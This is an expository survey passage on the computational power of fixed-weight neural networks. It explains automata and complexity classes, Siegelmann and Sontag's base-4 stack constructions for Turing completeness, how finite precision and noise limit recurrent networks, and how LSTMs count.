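# The computational power of fixed-weight neural networks with recurrent state or a scratchpad

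## Background on machines, memory and fixed weights

A neural network uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough, and after that they usually stay fixed. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that this is true of the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. Although the weights contain everything the network has learned, what it can compute is limited largely by how much information it can store while it runs and whether it can retrieve that information later.

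Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a clerk who follows a book of rules, may not deviate from it, and has an unlimited supply of paper for his calculations. In a fixed-weight network, the weights correspond to the book, and whatever changes during a run, such as the recurrent state or scratchpad, corresponds to the paper. Most of the theory is about how much of this changeable memory the network has.

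### Four machines

Theorists compare networks with a few idealised machines, mostly by posing tasks as yes-or-no questions about strings of symbols. A set of strings is called a *language*, and a machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others.

A *finite automaton* has a finite number of states and a fixed table. It reads the input once, one symbol at a time, and uses the table to find its next state from its current state and the symbol. Two states are enough to compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. One state means the count so far is even, and the other means it is odd. Akhlaghpour (2020), in *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation*, gives another example, finding the remainder when a number is divided by 7. This takes seven states, however many digits the number has, because if the remainder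 so far is r and the next digit is d, the new remainder is that of 10r + d divided by 7. No finite automaton can check whether brackets balance in every string, because brackets can be nested more deeply than its fixed number of states can track. The languages that finite automata recognise are called the *regular* languages.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* defines a *Turing machine* as a machine with finitely many states and an infinite tape divided into squares, each of which holds one symbol. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes, which way it moves and its next state. For example, a Turing machine can add two numbers if each number n is written as a block of n + 1 1s, with a 0 between the blocks. It erases the first 1, changes the 0 to a 1, and erases one more 1. The definition sets no limit on tape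 or time, so a function counts as computable even if computing it takes an impractical amount of either.

A *linear-space machine* is a Turing machine whose tape may be at most some constant times as long as the input. It can check whether a string has the form x#x, the same word twice with a marker between. It crosses off the first symbol on the left, carries that symbol in its state across the marker, compares it with the first symbol not yet crossed off on the right, and goes back for the next. The number of states does not depend on the length of x, because the crossings-out are on the tape. (Linear space is more than this task needs. A machine that keeps only a few position counters manages it too.)

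A *universal machine* takes a description of another machine and an input, and produces what the other machine would produce on that input. In Turing's account, a digital computer can do this because its store holds the book of rules as a table of instructions. A new job then requires new contents in the store rather than a new machine, "considerations of speed apart". He added that the computer must have adequate storage for the machine it imitates.

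### Time, space and the order of the classes

Time is the number of steps a machine takes, and space is the number of tape squares it uses, not counting the input. Both are functions of the input length n. P is the class of languages that can be decided by a Turing machine in polynomial time, and PSPACE is the class that can be decided in polynomial space. L is the class that can be decided in space proportional to log n, which is enough to store a constant number of pointers into the input. Turing machines with constant space recognise exactly the regular languages.

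A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the languages that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can recognise using AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates (a MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs are 1). It models computation that is very wide but only a few steps long. Each circuit handles one input length, so a language needs a family of circuits, one for each length n. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) points out that if nothing ties the circuits in a family together, even tiny circuits can recognise some undecidable languages, because the answer for each length can be built in. The usual remedy is to require *uniformity*, which means that a machine with very modest resources can produce a description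 of the nth circuit from n. The rest of this discussion assumes uniformity.

With NC1 for circuits of logarithmic depth whose gates have at most two inputs, the order is

TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P ⊆ PSPACE.

Nobody has proved any of these inclusions strict. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even whether TC0 = P remains open. The space hierarchy theorem, a textbook result, shows that sufficiently more space always allows a machine to decide more languages. It separates L from PSPACE, and therefore TC0 from PSPACE, so at least one inclusion between L and PSPACE must be strict. Most researchers believe that all of them are. Removing MAJORITY gates from TC0 gives a smaller class, AC0, which provably contains neither majority nor parity, although an automaton needs only two states to compute parity.

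TC0 provably contains languages that are not regular, such as majority, but some regular languages probably lie outside TC0, so the regular languages have no single place in this chain. Strobl and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a long series of rearrangements of five objects puts every object back where it started. A finite automaton can decide this with 120 states, one for each arrangement. The problem is also among the hardest in NC1, so it lies outside TC0 if TC0 and NC1 differ, which is widely believed but unproved. Many claims about what a transformer cannot do in one pass depend on that belief.

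### A step, a pass and a loop

A *recurrent network* reads its input one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, the recurrent state, from each step to the next. If h is the state and x is the incoming symbol, the new state is f(h, x). The weights determine f, which is the same at every step. Earlier input can affect later steps only through h.

A transformer has no such bottleneck within its input. In a forward pass, it turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and sends all the vectors through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention scores every position against the others, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and gives each position the weighted average of what the others contain. A small network then processes each position separately. In models that generate text, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions,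 and the model uses the vector at the last position to choose the next token. A longer input adds vectors but no layers, so the number of operations that must follow one after another stays roughly constant, which makes constant-depth circuits the natural comparison.

Running the network repeatedly provides more sequential steps. After each pass, the system appends the new token to the sequence and runs the whole network again on the longer sequence, with the same weights, until some stopping rule applies. If F(w) is the token that the network produces for the sequence w, each step replaces w with w followed by F(w). Although the pass itself is deterministic, in practice the system often draws the token at random from a probability distribution.

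Recurrent state is stored inside the network and has a fixed size. A state of d numbers with p bits each holds dp bits, however long the input is, and every step overwrites it. A *scratchpad*, or chain of thought, is stored in the token sequence. It grows by one token per step, and a token from a vocabulary of V entries carries at most log2 V bits. Existing tokens never change, so a model that has to correct an earlier note must write a new one and later identify which of the two is correct. The context window limits how much of the scratchpad the model can read in a single pass.

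*External memory* lies outside the network, in a file or a database. It permits overwriting and can grow as far as the hardware allows, but the network reaches it only through a programmed interface, which may add computing power of its own. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, mention an extreme case in which the surrounding software can run Python programs. The whole system can then compute anything computable, whatever the transformer does. In the design of Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, the language model acts as the processor and a plain dictionary of names and values as the memory. To keep the interface from adding such power, he restricted all traffic between them to what a finite automaton can do, such as simple pattern matching on text.

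### What b bits allow

Suppose that everything in a system that can change during a run fits into b bits: recurrent state, the tokens in the window, and whatever counters the surrounding software keeps. The system then has at most 2^b configurations. Since the weights are constant, the next configuration depends only on the present one and on the next input symbol. Write this dependence out as a table, with a row for each configuration and a column for each symbol, and the result is the table of a finite automaton. Different weights give different entries. They cannot add a row. (If the system picks tokens at random, the entries become probabilities and the number of rows is the same.)

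No such system can therefore check x#x for words of every length. There are 2^(b+1) bit strings of length b + 1, more than there are configurations, so two different strings x and y must leave the system in the same configuration when it reaches the marker. It then gives x#x and y#x the same answer, although it should accept only the first. Rereading the input does not help, because a machine with constant space recognizes only regular languages even if it can move back and forth over the input.

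A deterministic system with b bits of memory and no new input must return to an earlier configuration within 2^b steps, and it then repeats the same cycle forever. If b is proportional to log n, 2^b is polynomial in n, which is essentially why L is contained in P.

Turing called b, the base-two logarithm of a machine's number of states, its storage capacity, and put it at about 165,000 for the Manchester computer of his day. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a context window. If we assume a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens for illustration, such a window holds about 4.25 million bits, about 26 times the capacity of the Manchester computer, and doubling its length squares the number of possible configurations.

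By this argument, every computer ever built is a finite automaton, and nobody finds that description of a laptop useful. This limits what the argument can show. A bound of 2^4,250,000 configurations rules out very little on short inputs, and it matters only when a task requires the system to keep more than b bits at once. The theory still needs unbounded inputs, because Strobl and colleagues observe that once a maximum length is fixed, every language is finite and distinctions between many of the classes disappear. Turing justified the idealisation by saying that only a finite part of an unlimited store is ever in use, while "we can imagine more and more being added as required". Adding paper leaves the rule book unchanged, whereas enlarging the state of a recurrent network produces a different network with different weights.

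### Memory that grows

Under Akhlaghpour's condition, a computing system cannot be universal if its descriptor bounds the memory it can use. A neural network's descriptor consists of its units, connections, weights and activation functions. A universal system must therefore be able to recruit more memory after the input has arrived. A network with frozen weights can do this in two broad ways. It can use memory that can be extended, such as a scratchpad or an external store. It can also keep the number of units fixed and store ever more digits in a single number, as Siegelmann and Sontag did for recurrent networks in the 1990s, but this requires unlimited precision.

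Memory that can grow is not enough by itself, as Akhlaghpour also says. An automaton with a stack has unlimited memory but can read only the top item. It can recognize a word followed by its mirror image, but not x#x, a word repeated after a separator, because the first symbol it needs is at the bottom of the stack. Garrison (2024), in *Memory makes computation universal, remember?*, therefore requires both a state that persists from step to step and reliable access to earlier states. His construction logs every write with its tape position and time, and recovers the content of a square by looking up the latest write to it. The idea is sound, but the preprint's argument is loose. The state includes a head position and a step counter, which need more bits as the run gets longer, so a fixed number of bits per state would not be enough unless the system also spread these counters over the growing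 memory.

The controller can be very simple. Akhlaghpour remarks that people have found universality by accident in systems whose memory can expand. One example is Rule 110, a row of cells in which each cell updates based on its own value and those of its two neighbours.

### Turing-complete and universal

Many authors use these two words interchangeably, which causes confusion later. *Turing-complete* describes a class of systems. Cui and colleagues define a collection as Turing-complete if, for every function that some Turing machine computes, the collection contains an object that computes it. Different functions may need different objects, but the object for a given function must handle inputs of every length.

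A single machine U is *universal* if, given a description of any Turing machine M and any input x, it produces M's output on x. U stays the same for every M because the program is part of its input. For language models, this corresponds to putting each task in the prompt of an existing model rather than constructing new weights for it.

A Turing-complete class must contain a universal machine, because running a given program on a given input is itself a computable function. Other members of the class need not be universal. The class of all transformers with some kind of memory may be Turing-complete even if a particular trained transformer can run hardly any programs, and a proof about the class does not show whether a given transformer is universal. Usage varies in the literature. Akhlaghpour calls a system universal if it can simulate any Turing machine, and allows the descriptor to change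 from problem to problem, which this report calls Turing-completeness.

A weaker claim that resembles both is that, for each function and each input length n, there is a network that computes the function on inputs of length n, just as a circuit family has one circuit per length. Cui and colleagues, and Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, hold that many published proofs that transformers are Turing-complete establish no more than this.

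## Recurrent networks that store an unbounded tape in a number

A recurrent network whose units each hold a fixed number of bits is a finite automaton, however long it runs. In *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1991) removed that limit by letting each unit hold any fraction between 0 and 1, so that one unit can store a string of any length in its digits. They proved that for every function a Turing machine can compute, some finite network of such units computes it on all inputs. One of these networks is therefore a universal machine.

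Earlier networks were either less powerful or used more powerful units. McCulloch and Pitts showed in the 1940s how to build logic gates from units that output only 0 or 1, but N such units have only 2^N joint states. In 1987, Jordan Pollack described a universal network whose units multiplied one another's values, and he conjectured that this multiplication was necessary. According to Siegelmann's *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks* (1993), the conjecture was widely accepted for a time and was the main reason researchers built networks with multiplying connections. The 1991 result refuted it with a universal network whose units only add weighted inputs.

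The first construction kept its data in three counters and wrote the count n as the binary fraction 0.11...1 with n ones. A tape of m bits, read as a number, can be as large as 2^m, so a counter may need about 2^m digits to represent it. Siegelmann and Sontag later noted that this encoding slows the simulation down exponentially. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992) replaced the counters with binary stacks, and this version became standard.

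The network's state is a vector x of N rational numbers. At each step, the new state is σ(Ax + Bu + c), where u is the current input and A, B and c contain the fixed rational weights. The saturated-linear function σ changes each entry below 0 to 0 and each entry above 1 to 1, and leaves the rest unchanged.

### A stack in base 4

Let b1 be the top bit of a stack, b2 the one beneath it, and so on. A single unit stores the stack as

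q = (2b1 + 1)/4 + (2b2 + 1)/4^2 + (2b3 + 1)/4^3 + ...

A 0 on the stack thus becomes the base-4 digit 1, a 1 becomes the digit 3, and an empty stack is q = 0. Each stack operation is then a short piece of arithmetic:

- Reading the top bit: top = σ(4q − 2).
- Testing for an empty stack: σ(4q) is 0 if the stack is empty and 1 otherwise.
- Popping (removing the top bit): q becomes 4q − 2·top − 1.
- Pushing a bit b: q becomes q/4 + (2b + 1)/4.

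The stack 1, 0, 1 has the value 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64. Emptying it goes as follows.

| Stack, top first | q | 4q − 2 | Bit read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 55/64 | 23/16 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 7/16 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 |
| empty | 0 | −2 | none, since σ(4q) = 0 |

Pushing a 1 onto 7/16 gives 7/64 + 3/4, which is 55/64 again.

However many bits lie underneath, q is at least 1/4 and below 1/2 if the top bit is 0, and at least 3/4 and below 1 if it is 1. No stack has a value from 1/2 up to 3/4, the range over which σ(4q − 2) rises from 0 to 1. The function is flat outside that range, so the unit reads the top bit exactly, outputting either 0 or 1.

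Ordinary binary has no such gap. The stack 0, 1, 1, 1 would be 7/16 and the stack 1 would be 8/16, and adding more 1s below the leading 0 would bring the two values arbitrarily close. To tell them apart, σ would need a slope, and hence a weight, that grows with the depth of the stack. An empty stack would also have the same value as a stack of zeros. Written in binary, the base-4 code for 1, 0, 1 is 0.110111, or 11 01 11, which is each bit of the stack followed by a 1. These extra 1s carry no data but keep the gaps open.

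### Two stacks make a tape

With a second stack, the machine can store the items it removes from the first to reach those below. The left stack holds the squares to the left of the Turing machine's head, with the nearest on top. The right stack holds the square under the head and all the squares to its right.

Suppose the left stack is 1, 0 and the right stack is 1, 0, and the machine must write a 0 and move right. It pops the 1 from the right stack and pushes a 0 onto the left. The left stack is now 0, 1, 0, the right stack is 0, and the head is over the next square. An empty stack means the head has reached blank tape. A move takes a constant number of operations however long the tape is, because one multiplication by 4 shifts half the tape at once.

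The network also has to choose the right operation at each step. Its units add their inputs and cannot multiply a result by 0 or 1, so it uses σ to switch each possible result on or off. If x is 0 or 1 and v lies between 0 and 1, σ(v + x − 1) equals v when x = 1 and 0 when x = 0. The network computes four candidates for each stack's next value (unchanged, after pushing 0, after pushing 1, after popping) and passes each through such a switch. For a stack value q = 55/64 and the instruction "pop", the candidates are 55/64, 119/256, 247/256 and 7/16. The first three have x = 0, so their switches output 0, and the sum of the four outputs is 7/16.

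The machine's table of rules determines the switches. A row of units, at most one of which is 1, represents the current state. Other units combine that state with the top bits and the empty-stack tests, using σ(a + b − 1), which is the logical AND of two bits a and b. One input line carries the data, and another is 1 while data is arriving. A small subnetwork pushes each arriving bit onto the first stack.

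### The size of the universal network

In the 1992 design, signals pass through four groups of units, so the network takes four updates to simulate one step of the Turing machine. A computation of T steps on an input of length n takes 4T + O(n) updates. To show universality, Siegelmann and Sontag simulate a two-stack machine with s = 84. They derived it from Marvin Minsky's universal Turing machine, which has seven states and four symbols, by cutting the alphabet to two symbols and then replacing the tape with stacks. Their formula for the number of units, 12s + 50, gives 1,058, an estimate they call very conservative.

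Siegelmann reduced the four groups to two. For two stacks, the formula became 10s + 30, which is 870 units when s = 84. Another 16 units for input and output bring the total to 886. The abstract of Siegelmann and Sontag's 1995 journal version gives this figure and also states that a network can simulate a Turing machine in real time, with one update per step. The 886 units are for the two-group design, but the real-time result uses a different design with a single group. For that design, the thesis gives an upper bound of 5^(2p)·s + 2 units for matching rules alone, where p is the number of stacks. With two stacks and s = 84, that is 52,502 units, although Siegelmann remarks that not all of them are needed.

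Siegelmann and Sontag point out that no algorithm can decide, for every network of this kind, whether a given unit ever takes the value 0. Because these networks can simulate every Turing machine, such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. The same question is decidable for networks of 0-or-1 units because they have finitely many states.

### Where the memory is

The weights need little precision. Siegelmann remarks that fractions with denominators up to 4 and numerators from −4 to 8 are enough for the linear-time simulation. But the strings of digits in the two stack units grow during a run, because each symbol on a stack takes two bits. A computation that fills m squares of tape therefore needs about 2m bits across the two units, and a single unit needs all of them if one stack has to hold the whole tape.

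Real hardware fixes the number of bits in advance. A floating-point number uses some of its bits for a sign and an exponent, and only the remaining significant bits can hold stack symbols. A stack can always reach a depth of half the number of significant bits without rounding.

| Number format | Significant bits | Symbols per stack |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 53 | 26 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 12 |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning | 8 | 4 |

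(If the top symbol is 0, the 64-bit format has room for a 27th, because the leading zero is free. Intermediate sums can also cost a bit, depending on the order of the additions.)

Past this depth, rounding can make the stack impossible to empty. In bfloat16, a stack of four 1s is stored as 255/256. Pushing a fifth 1 should give 1023/1024, but the nearest number in the format is 1. Popping a 1 then gives 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, which leaves the stack unchanged, so the network reads another 1 however many times it pops.

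A designer could spread each stack over several units, but any fixed number of units would still impose a fixed limit. Adding precision, unlike adding units, leaves the weights unchanged. The same 886-unit network works at every precision and handles longer computations as the precision grows, so extra precision is like extra paper for Turing's clerk. However, the theorem requires unbounded precision, which no deployed network has.

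### A compiler for these networks

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) implements the construction in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. A user supplies a machine's table of rules and its halting states, and the package computes the weights directly, without training. It can produce a recurrent network of Siegelmann and Sontag's kind, or a transformer based on a 2021 construction by Wei, Chen and Ma. Bates works through only one problem, checking balanced brackets, and doesn't report accuracy on long inputs.

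In the recurrent network, one stack holds the unread brackets and the other holds the unmatched opening brackets. The four-layer version uses base 4 and 32-bit numbers, and Bates calls it stable for typical inputs. By the count above, its first stack can store up to 12 brackets exactly. His example for this network has six brackets, but his example for the transformer has 14, which would not fit.

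The one-layer version follows the Turing-complete real-time design and uses base 40 because it needs wider gaps between valid values. This makes it much more vulnerable to rounding error. Dividing by 4 is exact in binary arithmetic until the digits run out, but a fraction such as 39/40 has no finite binary expansion, so the first push introduces an error. Every pop then multiplies that error by 40. With the 53 significant bits of a 64-bit number, the most precise format that ordinary hardware offers, Bates calculates that the network can pop reliably nine times, enough to check a string of four bracket pairs.

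The transformer in the package avoids the problem by writing head positions and step numbers in binary, one bit per component, so Bates can describe it as exact in 32-bit arithmetic. But the user must set a maximum number of steps before the package builds the network, and a higher maximum requires a wider network with more layers.

### Real-valued weights

So far every weight has been a rational number. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in *Analog computation Via Neural Networks* that the network becomes more powerful than any Turing machine if its weights can be arbitrary real numbers, including numbers whose infinitely many digits follow no rule.

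For example, let h_n be 1 if the nth machine in a list of all Turing machines halts on a blank tape, and 0 if it does not. One of the network's weights is the number r = (2h_1 + 1)/4 + (2h_2 + 1)/4^2 + ..., which encodes a stack of all the h_n with h_1 on top. Given a string of n ones, the network copies r into a stack unit, pops it n − 1 times and reads h_n from the top. It therefore decides in about n steps whether the nth machine halts, which no Turing machine can do for every n.

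The general proof uses the same kind of encoding for circuits. Siegelmann and Sontag write a family of circuits, one for each input length, as a single infinite string of base-9 digits. Only even digits occur, which again leaves gaps, and the digit 8 marks the start of each circuit. On an input of length n, a subnetwork of 16 units shifts the digits out until it reaches the nth circuit. Fewer than 1,000 other units then evaluate that circuit on the input. All weights are rational except the one that encodes the family. If the nth circuit has S(n) gates, the computation takes time of order n·S(n)^2.

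Nothing in this requires the family to be uniform, so the answers to an undecidable problem can be built into it. Languages with non-uniform circuits of polynomial size form the class P/poly, and the theorem states that real-weight networks running in polynomial time recognise exactly this class. In exponential time they recognise every language, because a circuit of exponential size can contain the answer for each input of length n separately. The thesis by Siegelmann sets out how power depends on the kind of weight:

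| Weights | No time limit | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | Regular languages | Regular languages |
| Rational | Everything a Turing machine can decide | P |
| Real | Every language | P/poly |

If the weights are integers and all units start at 0, the units can only take the values 0 and 1, so the network is no more powerful than a finite automaton.

The objection to the last row is that the weight already contains the results of the computation. In the halting example, the network only looks up h_n. Somebody would have to supply r, and no algorithm can produce its digits, since a Turing machine running that algorithm could solve the halting problem. Consistent with this objection, Siegelmann shows in the thesis that there is an infinite hierarchy of networks between those with rational weights and those with arbitrary real weights, and that a network's place in it depends on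 how much information its weights carry.

Siegelmann and Sontag defend real weights as a model of physical systems. They argue that a resistance or a spring's stiffness need not be a computable number, yet it affects the system's long-run behaviour. They also grant that replacing such constants with rational numbers could give the same qualitative behaviour over any finite time. Their proof shows that an error in a weight grows by at most a constant factor per step, so in a run of T steps only the first O(T) bits of each weight can affect the answer. Any finite set of observations of a real-weight network is therefore compatible with a rational-weight one, and it is hard to see what experiment could show that a physical device had the extra power. The question does not arise for digital hardware, which stores only rational weights.

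### Smooth activation functions

All these constructions depend on the flat parts of σ, which remove small differences between inputs by returning exactly 0 or 1. Practitioners at the time mostly used smooth curves such as 2/(1 + e^(−x)) − 1, which approach their limits without reaching them. With such a curve, a unit that computes the AND of two bits gives slightly different outputs for the inputs 0, 0 and 0, 1, and this difference adds error to the stored data at every step.

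Kilian and Siegelmann (1993), in *On the power of sigmoid neural networks*, proved that universal networks exist for this curve too. Their network stores numbers differently, in the timing of "alarm clocks", which are pairs of counters that go off at regular intervals. Between alarms, the control units settle back towards a resting state, which stops them from corrupting the data faster than the network can repair it. The simulation can be exponentially slower than the Turing machine, taking 2^O(T) steps to simulate T steps. The number of bits of precision still cannot be fixed in advance, and Kilian and Siegelmann call their construction "exquisitely sensitive" to noise and rounding error.

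## Recurrent networks with limited precision, noise or added memory

A 32-bit floating-point number can store a stack of only 12 symbols, but it can store a counter that goes up to 16,777,216, because counting to n takes only about log2 n bits. At that limit, adding 1 has no effect because the format cannot represent the next whole number. In bfloat16 the limit is 256. At realistic precision, a recurrent network's computational power therefore depends heavily on whether it can keep a counter.

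Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, studied four common recurrent designs with finite precision and one update per input symbol. The universality proofs of the 1990s instead let a network read its whole input and then run without a time limit. Under the 2018 paper's restrictions, only two of the four designs can count.

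### How a gate makes a counter

A simple recurrent network computes its new state as tanh(Wx + Uh + b), where x is the input, h is the old state and tanh is a smooth function that maps every number to between −1 and 1. Suppose one unit counts the letter a by adding 0.1 each time, so that h becomes tanh(h + 0.1). Its value rises through 0.10, 0.20, 0.29 and 0.37 but levels off at about 0.61, after which another a makes no difference. A smaller step only delays this, and training tends to find a step that suits the lengths in the training data.

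The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, keeps a second set of numbers, the memory cells, outside the squashing function. Each cell c follows the rule

new c = f·c + i·g

Here f and i are "gates" between 0 and 1, and g is a proposed change between −1 and 1. The network computes all three from the current symbol and its previous output. Large weights push them to their extremes, and the cell becomes a counter:

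| f | i | g | Effect on the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Adds 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Subtracts 1 |
| 1 | 0 | any | Keeps the count |
| 0 | 0 | any | Resets it to 0 |

An LSTM can recognize the language a^n b^n, which contains every string of n a's followed by n b's, by adding 1 to a cell for each a and subtracting 1 for each b. On aaabbb, the cell goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The LSTM accepts if the cell ends at 0 and no a came after a b. The output passes through tanh, which maps 20 and 21 to values too close to distinguish, but the LSTM only has to test whether the count is 0, and tanh is 0 only at 0. For a^n b^n c^n, a second cell counts up on b and down on c.

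The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler relative of the LSTM in which one gate, z, controls both how much of the old state h is kept and how much of the new value g is added. The new state is z·h + (1 − z)·g, so the GRU can add something new only by giving up part of the old value. Because the new state is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1, it always stays in that range. The fourth design replaces tanh with the ReLU function, max(0, x), which has no upper limit. It can count a's in one unit and b's in another and compare the two, although Weiss and colleagues note that such networks are notoriously hard to train.

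Counters are still much weaker than a stack. After n symbols, k counters have at most (2n + 1)^k joint values, far fewer than the 2^n possible bit strings of length n. A counter machine that takes one step per symbol therefore cannot check whether a long word is followed by its mirror image, although a machine with a stack can do so easily. If nesting depth is limited to m, a stack of brackets of t types takes only about m·log2 t bits, and *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) shows that recurrent networks can handle this case at fixed precision.

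*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that simple recurrent networks with finite precision recognise exactly the regular languages, using a construction with ReLU units. This seems to contradict Weiss and colleagues' result for ReLU networks because the two papers mean different things by finite precision. If the number of bits is constant, every counter has a maximum value and the network is a finite automaton. Weiss and colleagues ignore that limit and ask whether the same rule keeps working as the input gets longer. Their description is more useful for 32-bit counters and ordinary inputs.

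### What the trained networks did

Weiss and colleagues also trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units on the two languages, and then tried longer strings.

| Language | Largest n in training | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| a^n b^n | 100 | Works well up to n = 256 | Wrongly accepts a^n b^(n+1) for n above 38 |
| a^n b^n c^n | 50 | Works well up to n = 100 | Wrongly accepts a^9 b^10 c^12 |

The GRU thus failed within the range of lengths it had trained on. On 1,000 random strings per language, many of them wrong by only one or two letters, the LSTM scored 100% and 98.6%, while the GRU scored 87.0% and 86.9%. Plots show individual LSTM cells rising and falling as counters should, but no such pattern is clear in the GRU.

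The LSTM learned the right method, but its counter drifts because training does not push the gates all the way to 0 or 1. If each a adds 0.99 and each b subtracts 0.98, the cell ends 0.01n above 0, which is a whole unit by n = 100. This explains why, on longer strings, the LSTM rejected a^n b^n but accepted the same string with one extra b.

### A hierarchy by memory

Merrill (2019) turned this comparison into a general method in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*. He multiplies all of a network's weights by a number N and lets N grow without limit, which drives every squashing function to its extreme values. The result is a *saturated* network. Its memory is the base-two logarithm of the number of configurations it can reach on inputs of up to n symbols. Saturated simple networks and GRUs have constant memory, and saturated LSTMs have memory of order log n, whereas storing every input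 in full would take memory of order n.

*A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) draws a finer distinction, between the LSTM and the quasi-recurrent network (QRNN). The QRNN resembles an LSTM but computes its gates from the last few input symbols rather than from its state, so it takes less computation to run. It can count as high as an LSTM, but its gates cannot depend on the count.

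A small task shows the difference. Given a string of a's followed by b's, the network must output the number of a's minus the number of b's, or 0 if that is negative. An LSTM does this by closing its input gate when the symbol is b and the count is already 0. To prove that a QRNN's state cannot do it, Merrill and colleagues use weighted automata, which are finite automata with a number on every transition. Such an automaton scores a string by multiplying the numbers along each path and adding the results. The correct answers to the task form a table with a row for each number of a's and a column for each number of b's. The rank of this table (the number of linearly independent rows) grows without limit as the table is extended, but a weighted automaton with s states can only produce tables of rank s or less. No weighted automaton can therefore do the task, and neither can a QRNN's state,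 because weighted automata can compute everything it can.

| Saturated network | Memory after n symbols | Within reach of weighted automata |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, GRU | Constant | Yes |
| QRNN | Order log n | Yes |
| LSTM | Order log n | No |

Extra layers that read the final state can close part of the gap. A QRNN needs two such layers to recognise a^n b^n, while an LSTM needs only one. However, there is a language that an LSTM can recognise without extra layers and a QRNN cannot recognise with any number of them. The theorems cover only saturated networks. Merrill and colleagues conjecture that ordinary trained networks follow the same order, and support this with training experiments.

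### Random noise

Rounding on a digital machine gives the same error every time, but an analog device, such as a circuit that stores numbers as voltages, adds a different error at each step. In the late 1990s, Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, studied networks whose state moves at random after every update. The network had only to answer correctly with probability at least 1/2 + ρ, for some fixed ρ > 0. Under a mild continuity condition on the noise, such a network recognises only regular languages. This holds however small the noise, even with arbitrary real weights and unlimited time, so these networks can neither simulate a universal Turing machine nor solve the undecidable problems that noise-free networks can solve in theory.

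The stack from the earlier construction shows why. Each pop multiplies any error by 4, so an error of one millionth grows to 0.26 after nine pops. That is wider than the gap between the codes for a top 0 and a top 1, so the network cannot read the tenth symbol. The network also cannot remove the error as it runs, because a stack of m bits has 2^m valid values between 0 and 1, and for large m some of them lie closer together than the noise. If a unit stores a single bit, its two valid values are far apart, and the network can push it back to the nearer one at every step.

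The general proof rests on a similar fact. Noise spreads each state into a smooth probability distribution, and only finitely many of these distributions can differ enough from one another to give reliably different answers. An earlier proof by Casey, for networks that never make an error, wrongly assumed that a bounded region has room for only finitely many separate intervals. Maass and Orponen point out that infinitely many fit between 0 and 1, such as the intervals from 1/(2i + 1) to 1/(2i) for i = 1, 2, 3, ...

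Maass and Orponen show that, for every regular language, some network recognises it without errors as long as the noise never moves a unit by more than a certain amount, which depends on the language.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so very large jumps are unlikely but possible. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, prove that a network with this noise can recognise a language only if a fixed number of final symbols decides whether a string belongs to it, apart from finitely many short strings. Such a network can recognise the strings that end in 0 but not those that begin with 0. It also cannot recognise parity, which depends on every symbol.

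The argument relies on large jumps: at every step there is some probability c, possibly tiny, that the new state is drawn from a fixed distribution independent of the old state. If the network starts in two different states and reads the same symbols, the difference between the two resulting distributions is multiplied by at most 1 − c at each step. If the network must be right with probability at least 1/2 + ρ, then once (1 − c)^r is below 2ρ, anything before the last r symbols cannot change the answer. For example, with c = 0.01 and a network that must be right 75% of the time, r is 69.

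For a well-built device, though, c can be so small that the theorem has no practical effect. Suppose a unit stores a bit as 0 or 1 and restores it at every step, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.01. The noise flips the bit only if it exceeds 0.5, or fifty standard deviations, which happens about once in 10^545 steps. Maass and Orponen's result matters more in practice, because even tiny noise quickly ruins a deep stack.

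Neither theorem covers an LSTM's counter, because both assume that the state stays within a bounded region. Errors still accumulate in the counter, since the LSTM's update rule doesn't correct a count of 3.02 to 3. But noise can help a network that needs only a few states. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports that adding noise during training made the states form stable clusters, which matched the states of a finite automaton, and improved generalisation.

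### Memory outside the number

A recurrent network whose numbers have limited precision can still store a tape of any length if it can keep adding more of them. Chung and Siegelmann, in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), attach two growing stacks to a recurrent network, one for each side of the Turing machine's head. Each stack item is a fixed-precision unit that holds p tape symbols. The network keeps only the symbols nearest the head, between one and p on each side, and a "guard" unit on each side records how many there are. When a side is full and another symbol arrives, the network pushes a block of p symbols onto that side's stack. When a side runs empty, the network pops a block back. For example, with p = 3 and eight symbols on one side, the network holds two symbols and the stack holds the other six in two units.

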